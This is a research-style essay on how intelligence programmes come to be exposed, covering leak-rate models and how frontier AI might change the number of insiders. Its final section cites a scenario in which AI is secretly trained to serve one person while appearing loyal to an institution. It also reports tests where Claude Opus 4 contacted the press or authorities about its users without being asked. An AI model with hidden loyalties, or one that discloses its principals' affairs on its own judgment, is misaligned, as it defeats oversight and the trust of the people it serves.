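On the night of 21 April 1956, after eleven months and eleven days of recording, a Soviet team pretended to find the tunnel by accident while repairing cables. Soviet officials then showed it to reporters, hoping to embarrass the Americans, but much of the Western press was impressed instead. Staging an accident let the KGB accuse its rival without exposing its source, Blake, and the deception worked for years. A CIA history of the discovery, dated 15 August 1956, described that night accurately, but as CIA's *On the Front Lines of the Cold War* notes,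 its writers did not yet know about Blake, whom the British arrested in 1961.

The tunnel's delay of less than a year is one of the shortest in this history, but it is a poor measure of how quickly rivals expose what they find, because Soviet intelligence had already known about the tunnel for 27 months and chose the date of its exposure.

### The UKUSA agreement

Partner governments kept a larger secret for much longer. On 5 March 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to share the foreign communications they intercepted. Both countries promised not to tell any third party about the agreement, as Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reports. The pact, later known as UKUSA, is still the basis of their cooperation. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement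 for first time*.

GCHQ and the NSA published the text of the UKUSA agreement in June 2010, more than 64 years after it was signed. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) announced the release of papers from 1940 to 1956 only, so later changes to the arrangement stayed secret.

The governments withheld the text of the UKUSA pact for 64 years, but its existence was public much earlier. In August 1972 the American magazine *Ramparts* published an interview with a former NSA analyst, Perry Fellwock, who described the agreement and its members, though he dated it to 1947. On that evidence, an insider exposed UKUSA after about 26 years. GCHQ did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, 34 years after the interview.

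None of the five governments is known to have revealed the agreement before the others were ready. Each relied on the others for intelligence it could not collect alone, and would have risked losing it by breaking the promise. Also, only a few people within each government knew about the agreement. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister from 1984 to 1989, wrote in the foreword to Nicky Hager's 1996 book *Secret Power* that he had learned from it how far his country was tied into the network.

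UKUSA is good evidence that partner governments can keep a shared secret for decades. It is weaker evidence that they would cover up for one another, because all five wanted the arrangement and may have seen nothing in it to report. The silence of half a dozen governments about Crypto AG is more worrying, because that operation deceived friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

| Secret | Who knew early | Since | Exposed | Gap in years |
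|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin tunnel | Soviet intelligence | January 1954 | April 1956 | 2.3 |
| UKUSA agreement | British and American agencies | March 1946 | August 1972 | 26.4 |
| NSA-linked Linux backdoor | Pangu Lab, a Chinese company | 2013 | February 2022 | about 9 |

### China's accusations against the NSA

China has become the NSA's most persistent public accuser. The Linux backdoor in the table is one of the earlier cases. Schneier's *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (2022) recounts that Pangu Lab noticed the hack in 2013 but connected it to the NSA only by comparing it with files that the Shadow Brokers later published. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Researchers Detail Linux Backdoor of NSA-Linked Equation Group* describes the lab's 50-page report, which named the Equation Group.

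A more detailed accusation followed that September. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defence research. Hong Kong Free Press' *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022) reported their claim that the hackers had stolen more than 140 gigabytes of data in recent years.

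Lina Lau, a security researcher in Australia, reviewed the Chinese reports in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (2025), on her blog inversecos. Much of the evidence resembles what Mandiant used against Unit 61398. The Chinese investigators said that 98 percent of the attacks took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. US Eastern time. They found none at weekends, at Christmas, or on Memorial Day and Independence Day. The hackers used American keyboards, and one of them forgot to change a setting in a script. The resulting error message showed the name of a directory that the investigators associated with the NSA. The hackers hid behind 54 relay computers and five proxy servers in 17 countries.

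The investigators also identified 41 hacking tools. Sixteen matched tools in the Shadow Brokers' files and 23 were about 97 percent similar. The remaining two were not in the leak, but Qihoo 360 said it had seen the NSA use them elsewhere.

Anyone could have downloaded the leaked tools since April 2017, which weakens this evidence. The Chinese investigators said the university had found some of the same tools during earlier break-ins, before the Shadow Brokers published them. If true, that would rule out most copycats, though not a group such as Buckeye that got the tools early. But the investigators gave no samples or dates for those earlier finds. They also masked parts of the internet addresses they listed, so other companies could not search their own records for them.

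Outside experts were cautious. Lau wrote that independent sources had not verified the accusations, and wished the investigators had explained their methods better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) records that some researchers doubted the story because it involved a tool more than ten years old that had leaked years before. That doubt is reasonable but not decisive, since agencies keep using old tools on old systems. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* also cautions that clues can be planted. The accusation seems plausible, given what is known about the NSA's work, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

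In a post on 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Tampering with it could cause widespread disruption because communications, finance and power networks need accurate time. The ministry alleged that the NSA had stolen data from employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks. Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) noted that the ministry claimed to have evidence but did not include it in the post.

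China's computer emergency response team did publish a technical analysis. *NSA‑Backed Attack on China's Time‑keeping Center*, by Efficient Ops, summarises it in English, including the names of several pieces of malware and the addresses of their control servers. One name, New_Dsz_Implant, apparently refers to DANDERSPRITZ, an NSA tool in the Shadow Brokers' files. The analysis gave outsiders more to check than the ministry's announcement had, but The Record found that neither China's allies nor private companies had backed the charge. By contrast, agencies from thirteen countries had signed an advisory about Chinese hacking that August. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation.

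China repeated the charge in August 2026, after the United States accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into the Justice Department, NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the American statement lacked evidence and complained that Washington had never answered the accusation about the time centre. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, also quotes an unnamed expert who said a group called NightEagle had been stealing from Chinese technology and AI companies since at least 2023. The article attributes such attacks to the United States but offers no technical evidence that readers could check.

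American accusations can be wrong too. Two days after its announcement that August, the Justice Department revised its statement to clarify that the organisations it had named were targets, according to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026).

### Why few neutrals believe a rival

China's accusations have the credibility problem that Carnegie and Carson describe. China benefits from portraying the United States as the worse offender, denies its own hacking and often makes its charges just after Washington has accused it of something. Neutral governments cannot tell from the timing whether the charges are true, because China would have reason to make them either way. They would need evidence they could examine themselves, or confirmation from someone without the same interest.

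A rival government can be believed when it has physical evidence. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Washington at first said that the plane had been studying the weather, but dropped that story after the Soviets produced the wreckage and a living pilot. In Berlin, reporters could walk into the tunnel. Evidence from a hacked computer is less persuasive, because the accuser controls the machine and the records taken from it, and outsiders have to trust that neither has been altered. The accuser's best substitute for physical evidence is to publish malware samples and full server addresses, so that companies in other countries can look for the same hackers.

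### Fellow members and excluded rivals

In a frontier AI club, the other member governments would probably be best placed to notice misuse. They might share data centres, security staff or intelligence produced by the same models, and could see that a partner was using its AI to watch its own population. But a member that spoke out could lose access to the technology and face questions about its own programmes. It might also have received the information from the partner under a promise of secrecy, like the one in the UKUSA agreement.

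Excluded states would have the opposite incentives. They would gain from any scandal that divided or discredited the club, and would probably assign their best spies to look for one. They might still stay silent to protect a spy, as the KGB did for Blake. If they did speak, many people would expect them to accuse the club whether or not it had done anything wrong.

An inspectorate that could receive secret evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, might help excluded states more than it helped members. A rival could hand over proof without publishing its sources, and neutral countries could rely on the inspectors' judgement. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors, so members could not appoint them all. Members could still withhold what they knew about one another, because better protection for secrets would make it safer to report a partner without giving them a reason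 to want that partner caught.

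## The delays compared, and what they say about leak rates

The Berlin tunnel stayed secret for less than a year and SHAMROCK for thirty years. The table compares them with sixteen other well-documented programmes. In seventeen of the eighteen cases, the evidence points to the United States or its allies. In the other, Triangulation, Russia's FSB accused the NSA without offering proof. The table omits the CIA's bulk collection, whose start date is still secret, and EternalBlue, which was a single tool within a larger hacking programme. The bulk collection of phone records was part of Stellar Wind, so it has no separate row.

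| Programme | Start | Exposure | Delay in years | Route | People who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | August 1975 | 30.0 | Official inquiry | Three in charge at the NSA, others aware |
| HTLINGUAL | 1953 | December 1974 | about 21.5 | Reporter | Not known |
| Berlin tunnel | May 1955 | April 1956 | 0.9 | Rival government | Few at the planning stage |
| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | March 1971 | 14.6 | Stolen documents | Not known |
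| CHAOS | August 1967 | December 1974 | 7.3 | Reporter | Not known |
| MINARET | October 1967 | August 1975 | 7.8 | Official inquiry | Not known |
| Crypto AG | June 1970 | March 1994 | 23.8 | Insider | No total, but people in half a dozen governments |
| BULLRUN | about 2000 | September 2013 | about 13 | Insider | Not known |
| Equation Group | 2001 | February 2015 | about 14 | Security company | Not known |
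| Section 94 | 2001 | November 2015 | about 14 | Government's admission | A few ministers, plus agency staff |
| Stellar Wind | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4.2 | Insiders | Over 500 in 2002, 3,033 by 2007 |
| fast16 | August 2005 | April 2026 | 20.7 | Security company | Not known |
| PRISM | September 2007 | June 2013 | 5.7 | Insider | Probably thousands |
| Stuxnet | November 2007 | July 2010 | 2.7 | Security company | Not known |
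| Flame | December 2007 | May 2012 | 4.5 | Security company | Not known |
| Regin | 2008 | November 2014 | about 6 | Security company | Not known |
| Longhorn | 2011 | April 2017 | about 6 | Security company | Not known |
| Triangulation | 2019 | June 2023 | about 4 | Security company | Not known |

The median delay is about 7.5 years. The mean is higher, at 11, because four of the programmes lasted more than twenty. Only Stellar Wind has an official headcount, which makes it very hard to calculate how often insiders talk.

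The table also has fewer independent observations than rows. Snowden's documents exposed both PRISM and BULLRUN, Hersh's article exposed both CHAOS and HTLINGUAL, and a single leak in August 1975 exposed both SHAMROCK and MINARET. That leaves fifteen separate disclosures.

| Route | Programmes | Median delay in years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies | 7 | 6 | 2.7 to 20.7 |
| Insiders and reporters | 6 | 10 | 4.2 to 23.8 |
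| Official inquiry | 2 | 19 | 7.8 to 30.0 |
| Stolen documents | 1 | 14.6 | |
| Government's admission | 1 | 14 | |
| Rival government | 1 | 0.9 | |

Each group is too small for its median to mean much. Before SentinelOne published its analysis of fast16, the median delay for security companies was a little over 5 years and the longest was 14. That one case raised the median to 6 years and the longest delay to 20.7. The median for insiders falls between 7.3 and 13 years, a range that contains no cases.

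The programmes that security companies exposed all began in 2001 or later, while both of the inquiry's programmes began before 1970. Because the periods differ as well as the routes, and recent programmes have had less time to build up long delays, the comparison also doesn't show that security companies work faster than insiders or inquiries.

### Truncation

Suppose programmes stay secret for anywhere from 0 to 40 years, with every length equally likely, so the true average is 20 years. Of 100 programmes that began 20 years ago, about 50 have come out by now, and the average delay on record is 10 years. The other 50 will come out over the next 20 years, after 30 years on average, but nobody can count them yet.

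Of the programmes that began only ten years ago, a quarter have come to light, and their average recorded delay is 5 years. A historian who compared older programmes with newer ones would see the average delay fall from 20 years to 10 and then to 5, even though secrecy had not changed.

This distortion, called truncation, makes it very hard to work out a leak rate, the chance per year that a still-secret programme comes out. At a constant leak rate of 2 percent a year, a programme stays secret for 50 years on average. After 20 years, a third of such programmes have come out, with an average delay of 9.3 years. At 10 percent a year, 86 percent have come out after 20 years, with an average delay of 6.9 years. The second rate is five times the first, but the average delays on record differ by less than two and a half years. The two groups differ much more in how many programmes are still secret,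 a number outsiders do not have.

Waiting reduces the problem but may never remove it. Some programmes end without anyone outside finding out, and agencies sometimes destroy the records, as the NSA did with MINARET's early reports.

### Swire's declining half-life

Peter Swire, the member of Obama's review panel who predicted faster leaks, borrowed the term "half-life" from radioactive decay to describe the time it takes for half of a group of secrets to come out. In a 2015 article for Just Security, he argued that this time was falling sharply for many intelligence activities, and that secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more were coming out well before then. American classification rules still reflect the older expectation. Agencies must declassify documents after 25 years unless an exception applies, and the rules become stricter at 50. Swire asked readers to imagine important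 secrets lasting only months or a few years.

He gives three causes: computing, the people who work in information technology, and new methods of spying. Computing makes secrets easier to copy and publish. Jonathan Pollard, who spied on the United States for Israel, took eighteen months to smuggle out over a million pages in a briefcase or a box. According to War on the Rocks, Snowden removed more in less time. Computing also helps outsiders piece together small clues, as intelligence agencies have long done. Amateur astronomers track spy satellites from the ground, for example, and outsiders uncovered the CIA's secret prisoner flights in a similar way.

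Swire cites the novelist Charles Stross, who argued that contractors moving from job to job feel little loyalty to any employer. Chris Soghoian, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, found that contractors looking for work were listing the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn.

The change in methods is the most interesting of the three. During the Cold War, American agencies mostly listened from outside the Soviet bloc, which their targets had no sign of, and relied on a few telephone monopolies that were used to keeping secrets. Today's targets use the same phones and software as everyone else, so the public has a stronger claim to know how agencies break into them. Hacking also leaves traces, unlike passive listening. Communications now pass through many companies with no history of working with spies. Instagram, for example, had 30 million users and 13 employees when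 Facebook bought it in 2012.

The table supports Swire on hacking. Security companies exposed seven of the eleven programmes that began in 2000 or later and none of the older ones. His main example is weaker. In 2015 it became known that personnel records on 22 million government employees and relatives had been stolen from the Office of Personnel Management. The theft is good evidence that governments guard their data badly, but a thief who keeps the data tells the public nothing. Swire himself points out that Soviet spies passed American secrets to Moscow, not to the public.

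The newer programmes came to light sooner, which fits his thesis, but most of the difference disappears when both groups are compared over the same length of time. The seven programmes that began before 1980 have a median delay of 14.6 years, and the eleven that began later have a median of 6. But the older group has had at least 56 years to come out, while Triangulation has had about seven. A fairer comparison counts only delays of up to 15 years in both groups and leaves out Triangulation, which is too recent to have stayed secret that long. The medians are then 7.6 years for four older programmes and 6 years for nine newer ones.

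The record was still incomplete when Swire wrote. The sabotage program fast16, for example, was then almost ten years old, and The Hacker News (2026) described it as previously undocumented in April 2026. Until that month, the table would have had no programme from 2005. The delay for fast16 is the fourth longest of the eighteen. The five programmes that began between 2000 and 2005 have a median delay of 14 years, almost the same as the pre-1980 group. Two of those five were still secret when Swire's article appeared.

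One long-lived secret does not refute Swire. Even if secrets had a half-life of seven years, about 13 percent would last as long as fast16 did. But its long concealment weakens the argument that hacking leads to its own discovery, because fast16 was an intrusion and somebody had uploaded a copy to a public malware collection years before anyone understood it. The causes Swire gives are plausible, and leaks may well have become more frequent, but the delays provide little evidence that they have.

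### Grimes's formula

David Robert Grimes, then a physicist at Oxford, worked from the number of people who know a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out long ago. His formula gives the probability L that an insider has exposed a secret after t years:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

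N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that all N keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of fatal leaks. He then treats leaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare, independent events.

To estimate p, he took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM stayed secret for about 6 years. For L to reach 0.5 in that time, the yearly rate must be the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 6, or about 0.116. With 30,000 people who knew the secret, that requires a p of 4.09 in a million.

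| Case | People (N) | Years to exposure | p, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic scandal | 500 | 6 | 245 |

In the Tuskegee study, American health officials observed Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. Grimes counts from 1947, when withholding penicillin made the study unethical, to 1972, when Peter Buxtun, a health service employee, exposed the study. The FBI case concerns unsound laboratory evidence used in criminal trials. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the evidence from 1992 and made the problem public in 1998.

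The highest p is 60 times the lowest. For a secret known to 1,000 people, the lowest gives a half-life of about 170 years and the highest about 3 years. Grimes used the lowest throughout, to be generous to the conspirators. He still warns in his summary that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", although by his own figures a group of 1,000 has only a 4 percent chance of exposure in ten years. The warning makes more sense given that he set the acceptable risk at 5 percent, a limit that 1,257 people would reach in ten years and 125 people in a hundred years.

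### Who counts as knowing

The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. Grimes acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about the programme, and chose the high number because it produces a low p. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the science writer Martin Robbins (2017) called 30,000 guesswork and objected that the real number could have been hundreds or even tens. He was right that it was guesswork, but tens must be too low, since the NSA used slides about PRISM for training. If 3,000 people knew, p would be ten times Grimes's figure, or about 41 in a million.

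Stellar Wind is a better case for the formula because the NSA counted the people it cleared. Grimes's method gives a p of about 60 in a million with the 2007 count and 360 in a million with the 2002 count, roughly 15 and 90 times his figure for PRISM.

When a programme is compartmentalised, its total headcount can be almost useless for estimating the chance of a leak. In *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, Schneier called Grimes's study interesting, then later added a link to an essay that he said debunked it. One of his readers brought up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 129,000 workers, and quoted a 1945 estimate from *Life* magazine that a few dozen people knew the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand others knew that it involved atoms. Over three years, Grimes's formula with his lowest p gives a 71 percent chance of exposure if every worker counts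 and about 1 percent if only a thousand do.

We can also estimate p from how rarely people with security clearances leak anything. Schneier (2013), in *Protecting Against Leakers*, was surprised that there had not been dozens more leakers like Snowden among as many as 4 million people with top secret clearances. The official count was about 1.4 million. Ten leakers in a decade among 1.4 million people would be less than one per million per year. But most of those people never see anything they would want to expose, so this rate is weak evidence of how somebody who discovers unlawful surveillance would behave.

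Even with an exact headcount, a single case provides little information about the leak rate. If a secret with a constant leak rate comes out after six years, its half-life could plausibly have been anything from 1.4 to 81 years (a 90 percent range). Chance alone could therefore explain most of the sixty-fold gap between Grimes's estimates.

### What the critics found

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the most thorough case against using such figures. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he argues that Grimes drew conclusions about all secrets from three that had come out. Secrets that never come out can't be sampled, however many there are, so estimates of p based on exposed secrets will tend to be too high.

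Grimes acknowledged that this might bias his results. He argued that p was probably still higher than his estimate for most conspiracies, because he had used such large headcounts. He may be right, since the two errors push in opposite directions. But nobody knows how many secrets remain undiscovered, so we can't tell whether the errors cancel out.

Hagen also finds the three cases too different to share one leak rate. Researchers had published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, so anyone interested could have learned of it, whereas exposing PRISM took careful planning and great personal risk. Hagen cites another objection, from the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed these three cases were not conspirators. Buxtun and Whitehurst were employees who objected to what others were doing, and Snowden had come across programmes he had no part in designing. Hagen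 accepts the facts but thinks Grimes could answer that all three worked inside the institutions and could find out what was going on. That answer seems right, and it also fits the Justice Department lawyer Thomas Tamm and the AT&T technician Mark Klein. But it means N should be the number of people in a position to notice, which is even harder to count than the number who know.

Another problem is the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Crypto AG's former head of development told the Swiss police the truth in 1977, but the public heard nothing for another 17 years. Hagen points out that people may confide in a friend or relative who tells nobody else. Robbins mocked Grimes's p, saying that if it were really so low, the word "gossip" would not exist, but such gossip rarely reaches the public. *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a philosophical article on the argument that somebody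 would have talked, counts a conspiracy as exposed only when a reputable news source affirms it. On that definition, p has to cover whether someone finds a reporter and convinces an editor, as well as whether they decide to talk.

Exposure may not defeat the people keeping the secret. The philosopher David Coady argues, and Hagen agrees, that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their purpose. Crypto AG remained useful to the CIA long after its exposure.

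### A probability that falls

The mathematical mistake in Grimes's paper concerns secrets whose keepers die or leave without being replaced. In his example, 5,000 people know the secret at first, their number halves every ten years, and p is 5 in a million. In the original paper, L, the probability that the secret has come out by a given time, rises to 0.12 after 14 years and then falls. L cannot fall, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

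Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), compared the falling curves to a medical study in which dead patients came back to life, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Robbins confirmed the error with a simple computer simulation. After 14 years, about 1,900 of the 5,000 people are left, and Grimes's formula treats the secret as if only those 1,900 had ever known it, ignoring the earlier years when more people could have talked.

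Grimes accepted the point the same day and published a correction on 1 March 2016. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, adds up the risk from each year separately, using an integral, so the probability can only rise. With one further simplification, the corrected formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−∫ pN(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

Here N(s) is the number of people who know after s years. In the example, the starting rate is 5,000 × 0.000005, or 0.025 a year. The group halves every ten years, which is a rate of decline of 0.0693 a year. Dividing the starting rate by the rate of decline gives a total over all time of 0.36, and 1 − exp(−0.36) is about 0.30.

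| Years since the start | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

The original formula therefore understated the conspirators' risk of exposure. But the corrected figures still give a 70 percent chance that no insider ever exposes the secret. With a constant number of insiders, by contrast, exposure becomes nearly certain if the programme runs long enough. This difference matters for agencies that could use AI to run secret programmes with fewer people. Robbins adds that surviving papers may still reveal a secret after the last insider has died.

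The simplification uses pN in place of 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes kept in his correction. For 5,000 people the two are almost equal, at 0.025 and 0.0247 leaks a year. Grimes's version is wrong for very large groups because it can never exceed one leak a year. It would give a secret known to everyone on Earth a 37 percent chance of lasting a year, and no secret could reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in less than three years. This explains why his estimates for the moon landing, climate change and the cancer cure all fall between 3.1 and 3.8 years when he counts everyone who might be involved, although the groups range from about 405,000 to 714,000 people. With pN, the faked moon landing would reach 95 percent in 1.8 years.

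The correction did not change Grimes's main conclusions, which assumed a constant number of conspirators, and both Robbins and the journal's editor, Chris Bauch, agreed on this. But Robbins objected that what remained was a standard probability curve with a value of p taken from only three examples. Bauch replied that three estimates of p were better than none. The economist Richard Tol answered that so few cases could not support any conclusion. Bauch's reply is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but p is still not reliable enough to predict how long a particular programme would stay secret.

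### Adding the other routes

Grimes deliberately left out exposure by outsiders. Yet security companies, burglars and a rival government exposed nine of the eighteen programmes in the table, and the number of people who knew may have made little difference to most of those nine. To include outsiders, one can add their yearly rate, c, to the insiders' rate:

L = 1 − exp(−∫ (pN(s) + c(s)) ds)

For malware on thousands of computers, c may be much larger than pN. Security companies add nothing to c for a cable tap, where most of the risk of exposure comes from insiders, official inquiries and foreign spies whose governments choose to reveal what they find.

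The delays also allow a rough estimate of the total leak rate that accounts for truncation. If the leak rate were close to zero, the few leaks would be spread evenly over the time available, and the average delay would be half that time. The eleven programmes that began in 2000 or later have had an average of about 20 years in which to leak, so a rate near zero would produce an average delay of about 10 years, compared with the actual average of 8.6. A constant leak rate of about 4 percent a year fits best, which means a half-life of roughly 17 years.

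With only eleven programmes, however, the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 14 percent a year. The same calculation gives about 6 percent for the seven older programmes, so it doesn't support the idea that secrets now leak faster. The eighteen programmes are also mostly large or technically remarkable operations that reporters, courts and researchers thought worth documenting, rather than a random sample. A cheap operation against a few activists might stay secret for much longer.

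## What changes when a secret programme runs on frontier AI

Surveillance and hacking programmes have always needed people to read messages, operate tools and maintain equipment, and several came to light because one of those people talked. Frontier AI can do much of this work, which may leave an agency with fewer potential leakers. But it also makes the agency dependent on AI companies and data centres, and it can produce detailed records of what officials asked for.

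### Fewer people who could object

Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them. It also warns that a small group could develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow".

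The same argument applies to surveillance. The NSA once asked the CIA for career operators so that young servicemen would not see the names on its drugs watch list. An AI model could have searched the calls without involving either group. If automation had cut the number of people cleared for Stellar Wind from 3,033 to 300, the yearly chance of exposure by an insider would have fallen by about 90% under the leak-rate model.

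That estimate assumes that automation removes the people most likely to talk, but there is some historical reason to doubt this. The lawyer Thomas Tamm, the technician Mark Klein and the administrator Edward Snowden all talked, and none of them was mainly employed to read intercepted messages. An agency that replaced all its analysts would still need people to install chips, repair cooling systems and approve the legal paperwork. AI may eventually take over much of the administration too, but it will probably replace the analysts first.

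Forethought also describes a more extreme possibility, in which somebody trains AI systems to serve one person while appearing to serve the whole institution. Staff operating such a system could help with misuse without knowing it. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as hacking and strategy, but replacing a room of analysts requires much less capable AI.

Losing these people would matter even if none of them would ever have leaked to the press, because refusal can change a programme without exposing it, as the threatened resignations over Stellar Wind did in 2004. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024.

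### Records that AI systems could keep

The same article gives a reason for optimism. AI systems often write out their reasoning and automatically create records, which other AI systems could search for signs of wrongdoing. Forethought therefore wants the American government to log all its use of AI and to treat the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee, and Congress's auditors would get more capacity to examine AI in national security work.

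A complete log would be much better evidence of misuse than stolen hacking tools, because it could show which official asked about which person, and when. An administrator who copied it could prove far more than Klein could with his wiring documents. Automation might therefore reduce the number of people able to expose a programme but give each of them more evidence.

But agencies do not always keep good records, as the destroyed MINARET reports and the FBI's uncounted searches show. An agency could switch off its AI logs. Government contracts often forbid the AI company to retain any data, so the company may have no second copy. A model's written reasoning can also leave out things that influenced its answer, so even a full log may not explain why the system singled someone out.

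An AI system might report misuse itself. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 had email access and instructions to act boldly. When the model came across serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes wrote to the press or the authorities. An agency would have little reason to give a surveillance system such access, and a message sent on a classified network would not reach a newspaper. A government could also reasonably object to a model that might misunderstand a lawful operation and disclose it.

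### Whistleblower law for AI workers

In 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about dangers from AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed whether legal protection for whistleblowers should extend beyond employees to people such as contractors. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and in September California passed a law on frontier AI, SB 53. The European Union relies on its AI Act and an older whistleblower directive.

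| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | Limit for secret government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself | Leaves out risks from lawful federal activity |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, and serious dangers | Creates no right to give secrets to the press |
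| AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Employees, contractors and others who learn of breaches through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Leaves out national security uses and classified information |

SB 53 was written to address catastrophic risks and would be of little use to somebody who discovered unlawful surveillance. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reading a million people's messages would do neither. The law also covers only a small share of a company's staff, so an engineer who set up a system for an intelligence agency might not be covered.

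Grassley's bill comes closer, because unlawful surveillance carried out with AI would violate federal law, and the bill would protect people who report it to a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. European law can also protect people who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive leaves each country's rules on classified information in place.

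People who work on secret programmes therefore depend mainly on the official reporting channels for intelligence employees. In January 2018, Congress extended protection against reprisals to cover intelligence contractors, closing a gap that Snowden had pointed to. The protection still covers only reports to approved recipients, and the government has weakened several of these recipients since 2025.

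*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government might safely run a single national AI project, explains that other rules for contractors may require a worker to show a "substantial and specific danger". This is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a system is. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Proof is easier in surveillance cases, where the worker can often point to a law that somebody has broken.

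Some researchers want international protection for whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would protect public officials, contractors, suppliers and family members who helped them, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also proposes cash rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. Scher models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also cites the 1973 order that produced the CIA's "family jewels".

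These proposals concern forbidden AI development. Such a treaty would protect somebody who reported a secret training project, but not necessarily somebody who reported that an approved model was sorting citizens' phone calls. Asylum might be the most useful of these ideas for an insider facing prosecution at home, though members of a frontier AI club might hesitate to shelter one another's leakers.

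### Claude and the raid on Caracas

AI companies are a newer kind of witness to secret programmes. On 3 January 2026 American special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. The raid was public at once, but the use of AI in it was not reported until 13 February. The *Wall Street Journal* then wrote, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a company whose software combines government data. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

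The report came 41 days after the raid. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) added, citing two unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not establish what Claude had done. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but played no meaningful role in capturing Maduro. Albergotti wrote that models like Claude usually made up 10 to 20 percent of an application Palantir built for a customer.

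The story seems to have come out because of a quarrel between the companies and the Pentagon. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, citing the *Journal*, reports that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. A senior defence official told Albergotti that the subject had come up at a regular meeting soon after the raid. A Palantir executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) later quoted Under Secretary Emil Michael, who also said that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid.

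Anthropic called the account of the exchange false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. The official version has more sources, but most are on the Pentagon's side of a contract dispute, and no record of the conversation is public. Even in that version, Palantir reported the question to the government, but nobody made it public. The press heard about it weeks later, when the dispute was already under way.

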